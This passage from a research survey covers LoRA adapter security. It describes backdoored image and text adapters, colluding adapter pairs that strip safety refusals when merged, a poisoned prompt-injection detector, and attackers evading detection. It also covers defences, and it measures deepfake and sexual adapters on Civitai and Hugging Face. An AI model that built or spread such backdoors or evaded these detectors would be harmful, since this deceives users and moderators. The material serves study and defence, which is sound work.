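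Textual inversions of faces fared much worse. At the same budget, likeness was 0.103 with the new method and 0.002 with the standard one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because private training can hide a particular photograph, but a face adapter has to reproduce the person's face. *IDDM* accepts that trade-off and lets users choose how far to weaken the link between their published pictures and their identity, provided the model stays private.

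Simpler defences have a similar drawback. When Wu and colleagues distorted the training pictures, loose recovery from DreamBooth models fell from 35% to 8% with one technique and 3% with another, but the pictures the models generated became largely unusable. Protection built in during training does, however, stay with the file after download.

### Hosted and locked adapters

Hosting an adapter does not reduce image quality, and it keeps the weights from customers unless the file leaks. Customers can still train on the images it produces.

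Locking an adapter's weights is meant to protect it even if someone copies it. Ahn and colleagues remove the strongest components from the base model's weights, fold them into the adapter, and keep part of the combined adapter as a key in secure hardware. In their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, users without the key got collapsed images, and the score for how well images matched their prompts fell from 0.267 to about 0.12. Users with the key got the original quality, and generation took 0.22% longer on a phone.

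The lock is less secure against someone who retrains the stripped base model. Retraining on 100,000 samples raised the model's score from 0.118 to 0.231, which recovers about three-quarters of the lost performance. Ahn and colleagues also exclude leaked keys from their threat model.

The lock may not protect an illustrator, because it depends on attackers having only the stripped base model, and the intact Stable Diffusion 1.5 is public. Someone could load the locked adapter into the intact model, and much of the style might still come through because the key consists largely of components taken from the base model. The main experiments do not test this. The lock suits a company with a secret base model far better than a hub full of public ones.

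*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* currently slows a language model by about 40%, and its designers say it prevents unauthorised use but does not keep the content secret. Running a fully encrypted model without ever decrypting it is far from practical. Yao cites 79 days for a run that takes 35 seconds on unencrypted weights.

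## Experiments with deceptive uploads and their detection

Locks and ownership marks protect an adapter's publisher, but sometimes the publisher is the one deceiving people. An uploader might give an adapter of an actor's face a meaningless name and leave the page blank so that moderators overlook it. To catch this, moderators have to find out what the adapter draws. Another uploader might publish a style adapter that works as described but also contains a backdoor, in which case moderators have to find behaviour that the description leaves out.

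### Searching for an undisclosed concept

Qiu and colleagues built SCOPE, a program that searches for the prompt that best brings out an adapter's main concept. With a good prompt, the adapter's images resemble one another and differ clearly from the base model's. The prompt should also match the inputs to which the adapter's weights respond most strongly.

Generating pictures for every candidate prompt would take far too long, so SCOPE starts with the weights. The singular value decomposition that *LoRAShield* uses to compress its edits also gives each pattern in an adapter's change ΔW an input direction *v* alongside its strength σ. When a layer receives the encoding *z* of a word, the size of the adapter's effect is:

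‖ΔWz‖² = Σⱼ σⱼ² (vⱼ · z)²

Suppose the strongest direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8), and three words have the encodings *z* = (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0.8, −0.6). Then (v · z)² is 1 for the first word, 0.36 for the second and 0 for the third, so the adapter responds fully to the first along this direction, weakly to the second and not at all to the third. Real encodings have hundreds of numbers. SCOPE takes the two strongest directions in each matrix and multiplies the two values, so a word has to match both to score well.

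It scores only the matrices whose input depends on the text alone, which are those in the text encoder and the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers. It can therefore rate a prompt without generating a picture.

The tokenizer often breaks names into pieces, so SCOPE also builds words from up to three fragments. It then assembles prompts from the best words and phrases and improves them by evolutionary search, which repeatedly recombines and alters the highest-scoring prompts. Each run maintains a population of 48 prompts over 100 generations. Every third generation, SCOPE also tries every possible replacement for each word or phrase in up to four of the best prompts. Over three runs, it scores tens of thousands of prompts or more.

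Only a few dozen prompts reach the second stage. For each one, SCOPE generates five pictures with the adapter and five without it, using the same random seeds. It drops any prompt whose pictures vary more with the adapter than without it. It ranks the rest by how similar their pictures are to those from the other remaining prompts and how different they are from the base model's. The moderator receives the top-ranked prompt and its pictures. The prompt is often partly gibberish, but the one for an adapter of Brad Pitt contained fragments of his name.

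At ten pictures per prompt, the second stage needs a few hundred pictures, while testing every prompt in the search this way would take hundreds of thousands or more. Qiu and colleagues did not measure the running time, so a hub cannot yet tell how long it would take to check every upload.

### Accuracy of the search

The benchmark has 164 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, a larger model in the same family. Of these, 48 came from public hubs, and Qiu and colleagues trained the other 116 on 19 public figures and 10 invented people. For each person and base model, they trained one adapter with a readable name as the trigger word and one with a meaningless string.

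They measured error as one minus the average CLIP similarity between pictures generated from the discovered prompt and reference pictures of the concept. An error of zero would be a perfect match, and they counted anything up to 0.3 as a match.

| Concept | SD 1.5, readable trigger | SD 1.5, meaningless trigger | SDXL, readable trigger | SDXL, meaningless trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.078 | 0.224 | 0.111 | 0.204 |
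| Invented people | 0.178 | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.358 |
| Anime characters | 0.123 | No test | 0.173 | No test |
| Art styles | 0.264 | No test | 0.249 | No test |

In the main comparison, which used adapters with readable triggers, SCOPE's average error was 0.114, compared with 0.383 to 0.509 for four methods that look for any difference between the adapter and its base model. Those methods tend to find side effects, since training on one face also changes how a model draws other things.

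But someone hiding a face is unlikely to use the person's name as the trigger word, so the results for meaningless triggers are more relevant to moderation. With those triggers, SCOPE's average error roughly doubled, from 0.129 to 0.252, and it exceeded the 0.3 limit for invented people on SDXL. The error for art styles was close to the limit even with readable triggers, which is discouraging for illustrators who want hubs to find disguised copies of their style.

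The scoring may also slightly overstate SCOPE's performance, because Qiu and colleagues used the same version of CLIP to choose the winning prompt and to grade it. They leave independent graders and human evaluation to future work.

In another test, the uploader knew roughly how SCOPE works and trained adapters to evade it. The reported percentages correspond to 29 adapters, of which 25 could still generate their subject. SCOPE missed only one of those 25. This is encouraging, but these adapters had readable triggers, and nobody has tested an uploader who combines unreadable triggers with training to evade SCOPE. SCOPE is also untested on Flux and other newer models that are built differently.

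### Checking for a concept named in advance

Yuan and colleagues' audit, described earlier, is narrower because it can test only for a concept that someone has already named. An older method, PEZ, turns example pictures into a prompt that a moderator can try on the adapter.

Qiu and colleagues compared both with SCOPE by asking about one correct and one incorrect concept for each adapter. They had to rebuild Yuan and colleagues' audit from its published description. The reported percentages correspond to 51 adapters:

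| Method | Correct concepts confirmed | Incorrect concepts confirmed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | 50 of 51 | 1 of 51 | 98.0% |
| Yuan and colleagues' audit, rebuilt | 51 of 51 | 5 of 51 | 95.1% |
| PEZ | 47 of 51 | 2 of 51 | 94.1% |

The rebuilt audit's five errors would matter more if it checked adapters against a long list of concepts. If it wrongly confirmed 10% of concepts, checking one adapter against 1,000 celebrities would produce about 100 false matches. A list of celebrities also leaves out nearly everyone who isn't famous. SCOPE needs no list, but if it recovers a private person's face, the moderator will have no way to tell who it is. The audit could then help if that person complained and supplied photographs.

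### Backdoors in image adapters

The search assumes that the main concept is the hidden one. With a backdoor, the upload's page describes the main concept and the hidden behaviour appears only on a secret cue, so the moderator would probably learn nothing new from finding the strongest concept.

In their main experiment, Lyu and colleagues trained adapters that draw a car normally but a cat, dog or plane when the cue appears. For each of these substitutes, they made 5,000 pictures with the cue and 5,000 without, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judge what the pictures with the cue showed. The backdoor worked in 99.8% of the pictures with the cue on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL. Pictures from harmless prompts matched the text nearly as well as those from a clean adapter.

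Ordinary training on a mixture of honest and misleading pictures achieved only about 5%, because the cue and the normal trigger word are so alike that it is hard to train a small adapter to treat them differently. Lyu and colleagues therefore needed a specialised training method. This makes the attack somewhat harder, though the published method is available to anyone.

The results were weaker for style adapters that produced sexual, violent or otherwise disturbing pictures when triggered. Success ranged from 75% to 88% across six styles and six kinds of content. Loading four backdoored style adapters at once reduced average success from 81.4% to 65.5%.

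*LoRango* (2026), which presents a competing attack, also found lower figures when it independently retested Lyu and colleagues' method. It reports 90.3% on SDXL, but the method worked in only 4 of 20 pictures on the newer Stable Diffusion 3 and 5 of 20 on Flux. The samples are small, and researchers testing a rival method may not tune it as carefully as their own. Still, the 99.8% figure describes Stable Diffusion 1.5 under good conditions, and users of newer models face a smaller risk from this attack.

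Li and colleagues retested attacks on fine-tuned language models under uniform conditions and also found that their success depended on the model. Some attacks that edit weights directly worked on earlier models but lost much of their effect on recent ones.

### Backdoors in text adapters

A slanted answer from a language model is harder to notice than the output of a backdoored image adapter, where users can see that a car has become a cat. In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (March 2024) put backdoors into coding and mathematics adapters for Llama 2, a language model from Meta. One version made the model speak badly of a particular politician. On a scale from 0 to 100, the positivity of its answers about the politician fell from 73 to 30 with the coding adapter and from 76 to 32 with the mathematics one. Another version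 inserted a company's name into answers about a competitor 85% and 92.5% of the time with the two adapters, while the clean adapters never did. Scores on coding and mathematics tests barely changed, so a user who checked only how well the adapter did its task would have found nothing wrong.

Liu and colleagues controlled the training data, but an attacker may not need it. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) poisoned six adapters that other people had published, including one for medical question answering and one that masks personal data. They used only the published weights and documentation, and the poisoned versions still did their original jobs. On four of the adapters, the backdoors were triggered by accident 50% to 70% less often than those of earlier methods, which makes them harder to discover by chance. The copier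 in the illustrator's case could do much the same with a text adapter, and the original author's good reputation would help the poisoned copy spread.

A backdoor can also disable a safety tool. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Travis Lelle trained an adapter to recognise prompt injections, which are texts written to hijack an application built on a language model. When about 4% of the training examples were poisoned, the adapter missed every injection that carried the backdoor's cue, while its accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed near 95%. A larger version of the same base model learned the backdoor from fewer examples.

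Lelle's backdoor also responded to phrases that were not in its training data. It activated on 96% of inputs whose cue shared a distinctive word with the original cue, but on only 17% of those whose cue had the same form without that word. A defender can therefore find the backdoor without guessing the exact phrase, if one of the test phrases contains the distinctive word.

### Adapters that are harmful only together

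Checking adapters one at a time can miss harm that appears only when people combine them. Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, trained pairs of text adapters to exploit this. One adapter writes in Shakespeare's style and the other solves mathematics problems. Used alone, each works as advertised and leaves the model's refusals of dangerous requests largely intact. When a user merges both, the model complies with such requests, even without special wording in the prompt.

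The table shows how often models gave a harmful answer to requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, as judged by HarmBench's own classifier.

| Model | No adapter | Style adapter | Mathematics adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 3.1% | 4.6% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 11.5% | 10.5% | 4.0% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 5.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 60.5% |

On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the merged models' rates were higher, at 80% to 91% with the same classifier. Ding used part of AdvBench in training, so the HarmBench figures are better evidence of how far the effect generalises. Merging alone did not cause the failure. When Ding merged each of the two adapters with an unrelated coding adapter, the rates were 16.4% and 4.3%, compared with 16.0% for the coding adapter alone.

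*LoRango* does something similar with a pair of image adapters. One adds a faint pattern to the model's internal signals. The other contains two components that nearly cancel each other out unless the pattern is present. With both adapters loaded, the model drew what the attacker chose in 97.9% of 3,000 pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 98.7% on SDXL. The success rate stayed at 87% or more with four unrelated adapters added. Mismatched pairs triggered the effect only 0.5% of the time. On Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, the attack worked in 19 and 16 of 20 pictures, far more often than Lyu and colleagues' backdoor.

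Each adapter alone still produced the attacker's choice in 2.8% to 4.6% of pictures, compared with none for clean adapters. A hub that generated 100 pictures from one of them would have at least a 94% chance of producing the attacker's choice at least once. A moderator would have difficulty recognising it, because image models make odd pictures for many innocent reasons and the moderator doesn't know what to look for.

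Ding argues that hubs cannot check every combination. A hub with 10,000 adapters has about 50 million possible pairs, and at one minute per pair a single graphics processor would need 95 years to check them. The number grows much faster for larger combinations. A downloader, however, has only one combination to check. Ding's merged model needs no secret cue, so a few dozen harmful test requests would expose it. Hubs could also start by checking adapters that people often load together or whose pages recommend each other. Ding expects attackers to use such recommendations, since the attack works only if someone downloads both files.

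### Scanning the weights

A scan that reads only an adapter's weights doesn't require knowing the trigger or running the model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculate five statistics from each of the four kinds of attention matrix in a text adapter. Logistic regression then uses these 20 numbers to classify the adapter as poisoned or clean. It classified every adapter correctly in a held-out test covering three families of small language models.

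Lelle also separated all the poisoned adapters from the clean ones on a language model with 1.5 billion weights, using a single statistic that measured how unevenly an adapter's changes were spread over its matrices. But on a model from the same family with 7 billion weights, the statistic's AUROC fell from 1 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. The random starting point of training affected the weights more than the poison did.

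The alarm threshold also depended on the adapter's rank. The threshold for rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Setting a new threshold for each rank fixed this. On a small Llama model, the original statistic was nearly useless, but other statistics worked perfectly on a set of six adapters.

Perfect accuracy on familiar models is therefore weak evidence that a scanner would work across a hub. The hub would probably have to train clean and poisoned adapters for every popular base model and rank, then recalibrate whenever a new base model appeared. It would also have to expect attackers to adapt. Ding tested the colluding adapters with SafeLoRA, an existing weight check, and most of their scores fell between those of a harmless and a harmful adapter, without a clear gap.

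### Probing behaviour

Lelle's other detector adds various short phrases to the start of the adapter's inputs and checks which ones change its answers. One measure detects a single phrase with an unusually large effect, and the other a general shift across many phrases. On a set of 34 adapters, the detector was perfect when some of the test phrases resembled the cue. When none did, it caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms. Lelle considers this detector the more practical of the two because the same settings worked on the larger model and on the Llama model. However, the single-phrase measure failed completely on a second, very different cue.

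Lyu and colleagues suggest detecting backdoors in image adapters by comparing pairs of related phrases, such as an object's name with and without a common adjective. A clean adapter changes the similarity between the two phrases only slightly, but their backdoored adapter sharply reduced it. They demonstrated this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but did not report how many poisoned adapters the method catches or how often it flags clean ones. A harmless adapter that uses an everyday phrase as its trigger might cause a similar drop.

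Whether hubs can use any of these detectors will probably depend on how often they raise false alarms. On a hub with 100,000 adapters, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 1,000 clean uploads, and a handful of poisoned ones would be hard to find among them. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%, researchers would have to test about 300 clean adapters without a false alarm, but Lelle's weight scans on the larger model included only four clean adapters.

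### Repairing a suspect adapter

Repairing an adapter rather than deleting it makes sense for someone who needs that adapter, or who wants to treat every download as a precaution. Liu and colleagues found a crude repair while studying where their backdoors were located. Removing the parts of the mathematics adapter that modify the model's feed-forward layers cut how often the model inserted the company's name from 92.5% to 35%, without lowering the adapter's mathematics score. This worked because the backdoor happened to be in those parts, but an attacker could train an adapter without them.

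Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, published a more general repair in November 2026. It targets backdoors that make a language model answer requests it should refuse. It runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and records the internal signals *h* at each layer. The difference between the averages is the refusal direction:

r = average h (harmful requests) − average h (harmless requests)

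Huo and colleagues compared this direction in the base model and in the model with the adapter loaded. A clean adapter shifted it moderately and five backdoored ones shifted it much more, though with only one clean adapter the comparison cannot give a false-alarm rate. The repair then pushes the signals back towards refusal while the model runs:

h′ = h + 1.1b + 0.6o

Here *b* is the base model's refusal direction and *o* is the part of the adapted model's direction perpendicular to *b*, both scaled to length 1. The patch applies this to the last eight layers and leaves the files unchanged.

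The table shows how often the backdoors worked, averaged over five types of attack.

| Model | Mathematics adapter, before | After | Common-sense adapter, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 76.8% | 39.0% | 73.5% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 73.7% | 40.2% | 75.4% | 60.4% |
| Mistral, 7B | 78.2% | 50.1% | 78.6% | 71.1% |

The patch reduced the backdoors' success rate much more than three existing repairs, which hardly changed it. It took about 15 seconds to build on Llama 3 and less than 20 seconds on every model, and it lowered mathematics accuracy by one to two percentage points. But the backdoors still worked between 39% and 71% of the time, so the patch reduces the risk without making an untrusted adapter safe. Stronger settings reduced one attack's success rate to 10%, but mathematics accuracy fell from 71% to 66%.

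The average relative reduction fell from 56% to 22% when the attacker knew about the patch and trained the adapter to resist it. Because the method steers the model towards refusal, it is also unlikely to help against adapters that insert advertising or slander. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that this limitation is common, since defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks from another.

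### Evidence from public hubs

None of these studies documents a backdoored or colluding adapter that a real attacker published on a hub. The researchers made the poisoned adapters themselves, and the files that one team uploaded to Civitai and Liblib stayed private. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that no such adapters are in circulation, because hubs generally don't check for backdoors and none of these teams reports running a detector on a hub's whole collection.

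People have re-uploaded adapters of real people under names that reveal nothing, but experiments have not yet measured how well a search finds such files. All 48 public adapters in Qiu and colleagues' benchmark had trigger words that revealed their concept, and the 58 with meaningless trigger words came from the team's own lab.

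## Measurements of what hubs host and what users request

Experiments can show what an attacker could do with an adapter, but not how many people try. To find out, researchers have collected public records from Civitai and Hugging Face, such as names, tags, descriptions and download counts, and two teams have studied what users request. The large counts of Civitai all end by January 2025, when anyone could still openly publish adapters of real people. The site banned such adapters that May.

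### Explicit content on Civitai

Wei and colleagues (2024) conducted the first large study of the site, covering 87,000 models and 2 million images. According to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026), they found that people who made abusive images and models often became more prominent there. Wagner and Cetinić report that the study also found that explicit images attracted more engagement than ordinary ones.

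Wagner and Cetinić used the rating that Civitai gives each picture, from PG to XXX, and found that the share rated above PG rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. The 80% includes pictures that are not pornographic, because PG-13, the level just above PG, covers revealing clothes and light gore. Ghosh and colleagues set their threshold one level higher, at R, which starts with partial nudity, so the two papers' percentages are not comparable.

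Civitai assigns the ratings using Amazon's image-recognition service, other classifiers and human reviewers. Wagner and Cetinić warn that such classifiers wrongly mark pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men. A constant bias would not make the share double, but a change in the site's tools or in who posts there might explain part of the rise.

They also used a program to estimate the age and gender of people in a sample of 40,636 pictures. It detected 29,073 people, with about six women for every man, and estimated the women's average age at 24 and the men's at 31. The program recognises only two genders and may be less accurate for people with darker skin.

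### Two counts of adapters of real people

Hawkins and colleagues counted models of real people on Civitai by collecting the records of every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. An initial check found that models with this tag were almost always meant to produce photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person. There were 34,439 such models, which people had downloaded 14,908,183 times, and 80% of the models were LoRAs.

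The models averaged 433 downloads each. The hundred most popular accounted for about 1.4 million downloads, just under 10% of the total. Downloads were spread much more widely than on Hugging Face, where 200 models account for about half of all downloads. Removing only the best-known celebrity models would therefore have left most of the supply in place.

Wagner and Cetinić instead used the "person of interest" flag in Civitai's records, which marks models that imitate a real individual. On 19 January 2025, 33,804 of the 221,304 adapters on the site (15.27%) had this flag.

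Qiu and colleagues cite this percentage as the share of Civitai's "model assets" that target real people, and use it to argue for a tool that finds undisclosed concepts. The 221,304 files include only adapters and leave out 9,948 complete models. More importantly, all 33,804 were already identified in Civitai's own records as imitations of real people. The percentage is therefore good evidence of how common such adapters were, but not of how many adapters hid their subject.

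Wagner and Cetinić found that many of the flagged adapters had names in which numbers or symbols replaced similar-looking letters, which they interpret as a way to evade detection or moderation. A count of these adapters excludes any whose disguised names kept them from being flagged.

The two totals are close, which mildly supports both, but they are based on different markers and the overlap between them is unknown. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that their tag could include models that don't belong and miss others that do.

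### Uploaders and growth

A fairly small group supplied the celebrity models. Hawkins and colleagues counted 2,804 accounts, one of which had published 975 models. About half of the accounts (1,397) had published one model each, together about 4% of the total, and the rest had published the other 96%. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning the busiest uploaders. These numbers support the idea, although a banned user can open another account or move to another hub.

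Money on the site doesn't explain much of this activity. Users can tip uploaders in Buzz, but all the celebrity models together had received only about 1.5 million Buzz, worth roughly $1,500, or less than five cents per model. Uploaders may have earned more elsewhere, which the site's records would not include.

The first model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai appeared in November 2022, the month the site opened. In December 2024, users uploaded almost 2,400 such models. Monthly uploads jumped in August 2024, when Flux was released. The release is a plausible cause because Flux produces better pictures than earlier open models and people can train LoRAs for it cheaply, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

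Hawkins and colleagues then examined 15,349 models from both hubs by hand. They searched for names containing "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" and dropped models with fewer than 250 total downloads on Civitai or fewer than 10 a month on Hugging Face. On Civitai they kept only LoRAs. They judged from each model's name and description whether its maker intended it to depict a real person.

| Hub and base model | Models examined | Models of real people | Share |
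|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai, Stable Diffusion | 7,119 | 799 | 11% |
| Civitai, Flux | 3,072 | 1,085 | 35% |
| Hugging Face, Stable Diffusion | 3,872 | 11 | 0.3% |
| Hugging Face, Flux | 1,286 | 186 | 14% |

Among the Flux LoRAs that people uploaded to Civitai in December 2024, the share depicting real people reached 44.3%.

At the time, Hugging Face hosted far fewer of these models. Its rules already banned content published without the consent of the people it represents, while Civitai's rules restricted only how pictures on the site could show real people. After Civitai's ban, however, 404 Media counted more than 5,000 models of real people that users had re-uploaded to Hugging Face. That total and the 197 in the table come from different search methods, so their ratio is not a growth rate.

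### Who the adapters depict

Of the roughly 2,080 models of real people in the hand-labelled set, 96% depicted women, and these models received 98% of the downloads on Civitai. Among the hundred most-downloaded celebrity models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Hawkins and colleagues inferred gender from names, which may cause a few errors, but far too few to change the result.

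The tags alone would have been weaker evidence, because nearly 80% of the celebrity models were tagged neither "female" nor "male". Uploaders had tagged 6,883 as "female" and 99 as "male". The hand-labelled set provides the missing labels for popular models. Less popular ones might differ, though there is no obvious reason why they should.

Wagner and Cetinić tried to identify everyone the flagged adapters depicted. They turned disguised names back into ordinary letters, extracted the personal names with a language-processing program, and asked the language model DeepSeek for each person's likely profession and country. Removing fictional characters, groups and uncertain cases left 16,078 people. This means a typical person had one or two adapters, and the market extended well beyond a few superstars.

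Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among women and public figures among men. Most of the people were associated with wealthy countries, especially the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Voice actors were unusually common among those associated with Japan. DeepSeek probably got some of these details wrong, particularly for less famous people.

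Some of the people depicted were not widely known. Hawkins and colleagues found more than 1,000 celebrity models with Instagram tags, including one of a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Because 20 photographs can be enough to train an adapter, anyone who regularly posts photos of themselves online has probably published enough.

### Signs of sexual purpose

The number of these adapters made for pornography is much harder to estimate. Civitai banned sexual images of real people but allowed the adapters themselves, so uploaders could comply by avoiding explicit sample images and descriptions. Among the 34,439 celebrity models, 4,998 had the tag "sexy", 77 had "nude" and 46 had "nsfw" (not safe for work). The estimate therefore ranges from 0.1% to 14.5% depending on the tag, and uploaders had a reason to avoid the most explicit tags.

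Uploaders were occasionally more candid in their descriptions. The maker of one adapter of an adult performer wrote that its training images were explicit and that its outputs tended to be explicit too. Other uploaders asked users not to make sexual images, but took no technical steps to prevent it.

In the hand-labelled set, 257 models counted both as sexual and as depicting a real person, which Hawkins and colleagues say was usually because the person worked in adult entertainment. In those cases the sexual label reflects the person's job, and an innocuously named adapter of a mainstream actress may be just as likely to be used to make pornography.

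Wagner and Cetinić examined the training captions that often remain in adapter files. Of the 40,000 most-downloaded models and adapters, they could identify the captioning tool for about 11,000. More than 70% of the adapters they analysed had captions from tools based on Danbooru, an anime image board whose users label pictures in great sexual detail. Only 14% had captions from the main alternative, which has no explicit sexual terms.

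About half of the files with readable captions contained at least one term from Danbooru's "sex" category. About 5.6% contained terms for sexualised drawings of children, and 2.1% contained the word "rape". Most of these files were not adapters of real people, since the sample covered everything popular on the site. Among the adapters flagged as depicting real people, 42.6% had Danbooru terms, but these include harmless labels such as "1girl", so the makers did not necessarily use sexual photographs.

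A hub could run the same check on every upload without generating any images. But people can easily remove captions before uploading, so the check would mostly catch those who had not tried to hide their captions.

Hugging Face's mixture was the opposite of Civitai's. It hosted few models of real people, but general-purpose sexual models accounted for about 700,000 downloads a month in the hand-labelled set, or 10% of the total. Users can load a non-sexual adapter of a real person's face into one of these models, and a search for files that are both sexual and about a real person would miss that combination.

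### Paid requests

Civitai's bounty system gives some evidence of what users want enough to pay for. A user posts a description, example pictures and a reward in Buzz, and other users compete to supply the result. Ghosh and colleagues collected the 4,847 publicly listed requests posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. About 84% had ended with an award.

Most requests were for reusable tools rather than single pictures. LoRAs accounted for 2,984 of them, about 62%, and images for 1,475.

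Ghosh and colleagues first counted a request as explicit if any of its example pictures had a Civitai rating of R or higher, which covered 43% of requests. They then used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to sort the remaining requests by theme and find those that asked for explicit material in words, which raised the share to 48%. The weekly share of explicit requests passed half by September 2024 and continued to rise.

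About 7% of the requests (323) were for pictures or models of real people. Of these, 289 were for women, 31 for men and one for a non-binary person. The other two named several people or nobody in particular. Actors were again the largest group.

A person checked every request that GPT-4.1 had marked as involving a real individual and removed 23 mistakes. Nobody checked all the requests the model had not marked, so it may have missed some. Misses are most likely among explicit requests, because the model refused to process their pictures and used only titles and descriptions. The count of explicit requests, 24 of 323, is probably the least reliable number in the study.

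It may also be too low because Civitai prohibited explicit pictures of real people. A buyer could ask for an ordinary likeness and make the sexual pictures later at home.

#### How well the site's warnings worked

Civitai placed a notice on some requests for real people, stating that the site allowed only work-safe pictures and non-commercial use and offering the person or their lawyer a way to ask for the request's removal. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the non-explicit requests for real people but on only 58.3% of the explicit ones.

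The notice was missing from 43 of 299 non-explicit requests and 10 of 24 explicit ones. There were few explicit requests, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Civitai's method for deciding where to place the notice isn't public. If it relied on buyers to declare that a request involved a real person, those requesting explicit material had the most reason not to do so.

Even where the notice appeared, it did not stop anyone. It was a request for non-commercial use on a page where someone was offering money. Civitai banned paid requests for depictions of real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues still found such requests on the site when they wrote their paper.

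Four buyers claimed a kind of consent. Three said they wanted a likeness of themselves, and one, after other users questioned the request, said the pictures showed his wife. The site could not check any of these claims, nor could the wife confirm or deny the one about her.

Rewards averaged only $6.00 for explicit requests and $5.30 for the rest, though some buyers arranged extra payments in the comments, so real spending was higher. The busiest 20% of buyers posted 56% of the requests involving real people, a slightly larger share than for other requests. As with uploaders, a hub could start by reviewing at most a few hundred accounts.

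### Requests to image editors on Hugging Face

Image editors, a newer kind of tool, can alter a single photograph of a person according to an instruction, without an adapter of that person. Hugging Face hosts many of these editors in Spaces, its collection of small browser apps. Spaces had 1.5 million apps in July 2026. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) audited these editors for AI Forensics, a technology watchdog.

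They first looked for safeguards in the apps' code. On 25 June 2026 they collected up to 100 of the most-liked apps for each of 14 kinds of generation task, and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Of the nearly 500 apps reviewed, only 3% (about 15) checked the finished picture for explicit content, and none checked the user's prompt or photograph.

The language model may have misread some of the code, and the result covers only popular apps. An app without its own filter might also rely on a model that refuses such requests. Bouchaud and Semenzin tested this by giving the nine models behind the highest-ranked image editors a single plain instruction to undress an AI-generated woman, and seven complied. The sample is small, but the team didn't try to bypass any safeguards, so the request was easy to refuse.

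They then published their own image editors and recorded what people typed. The apps did not advertise sexual uses, told users not to submit personal information, and always returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week the apps received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Another AI model classified these, and the researchers checked some of its answers by hand.

| Requests | Share | Approximate number |
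|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 790 |
| Undressing or sexualising a person in the photograph | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Showing a recognisable public figure | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

Women were the target in 95% of the requests to undress or sexualise someone.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because apps that advertise sexual uses would attract more such requests. That reasoning holds for those apps, but the figure may be too high for ordinary ones. To protect users' privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or addresses, so they could not tell how many people made the 1,081 requests. Someone who wanted a sexual picture and kept getting an error message may have reworded the request several times, and each version would count as a new request. People who wanted a background removed may have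 given up after one attempt. The experiment is strong evidence that many requests to such apps are abusive, but it doesn't establish that three-quarters of users are abusers.

It also isn't known how many of the photographs showed real people, since some users may have uploaded AI-generated ones. Still, the share of public figures was low compared with the Civitai counts, which are full of celebrities, and this suggests that the people most at risk from image editors are private individuals. But the audit did not test adapters, so its percentages cannot be applied to people who download adapters.

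#### Hugging Face's response

A letter of 30 July 2026 from Senator Margaret Hassan, the senior minority member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), relays Hugging Face's reply to the magazine *Wired*. The company acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image editors used safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning results across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked what had prevented this, how many apps the company had removed, and how a depicted person could report an app. She asked for answers by 20 August.

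The technical objection to filtering every request has some force, because outside developers write the apps and each app handles prompts in its own way. But a hub has other options, such as testing the apps. On its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics announced on 5 August that it had built a prototype that tests whether an app can produce non-consensual intimate imagery, and had used it to find such apps on Hugging Face. The page gives no error rates, so it is early evidence that testing apps is feasible, but it does not show how accurate testing would be across 1.5 million of them.

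Hugging Face also hosted adapters with openly sexual purposes. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models for making pornographic pictures of female celebrities. Their file names were explicit, so a text search would have been enough to find them.

### Use that leaves no public record

Download counts are a poor guide to harm, because one person may never open a downloaded file while another may make thousands of pictures with it or pass it to a private group. The 14.9 million downloads of celebrity models therefore don't measure the number of users or pictures. Hawkins and colleagues made no pictures with the models, for ethical reasons, so they could not say how convincing or how sexual the results would be.

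The pictures posted on Civitai do not fill this gap, because the site prohibited explicit pictures of real people and anyone who made one had good reason not to post it. The 40 million pictures in Wagner and Cetinić's data are thus least informative about the most harmful use. None of the counts include people who train adapters themselves and exchange them in private chats. Hawkins and colleagues expect that the worst material, including sexual images of children, circulates mainly in such places.

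None of these studies measures the misuse that the watermark of Feng and colleagues and the *LoRAShield* edit are meant to prevent, in which an owner publishes a concept and a downloader abuses it. Measuring it would require knowing which uploaders own what they publish. For models of real people, few appear to. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of the depicted person's consent in any of the model descriptions they examined on Hugging Face.

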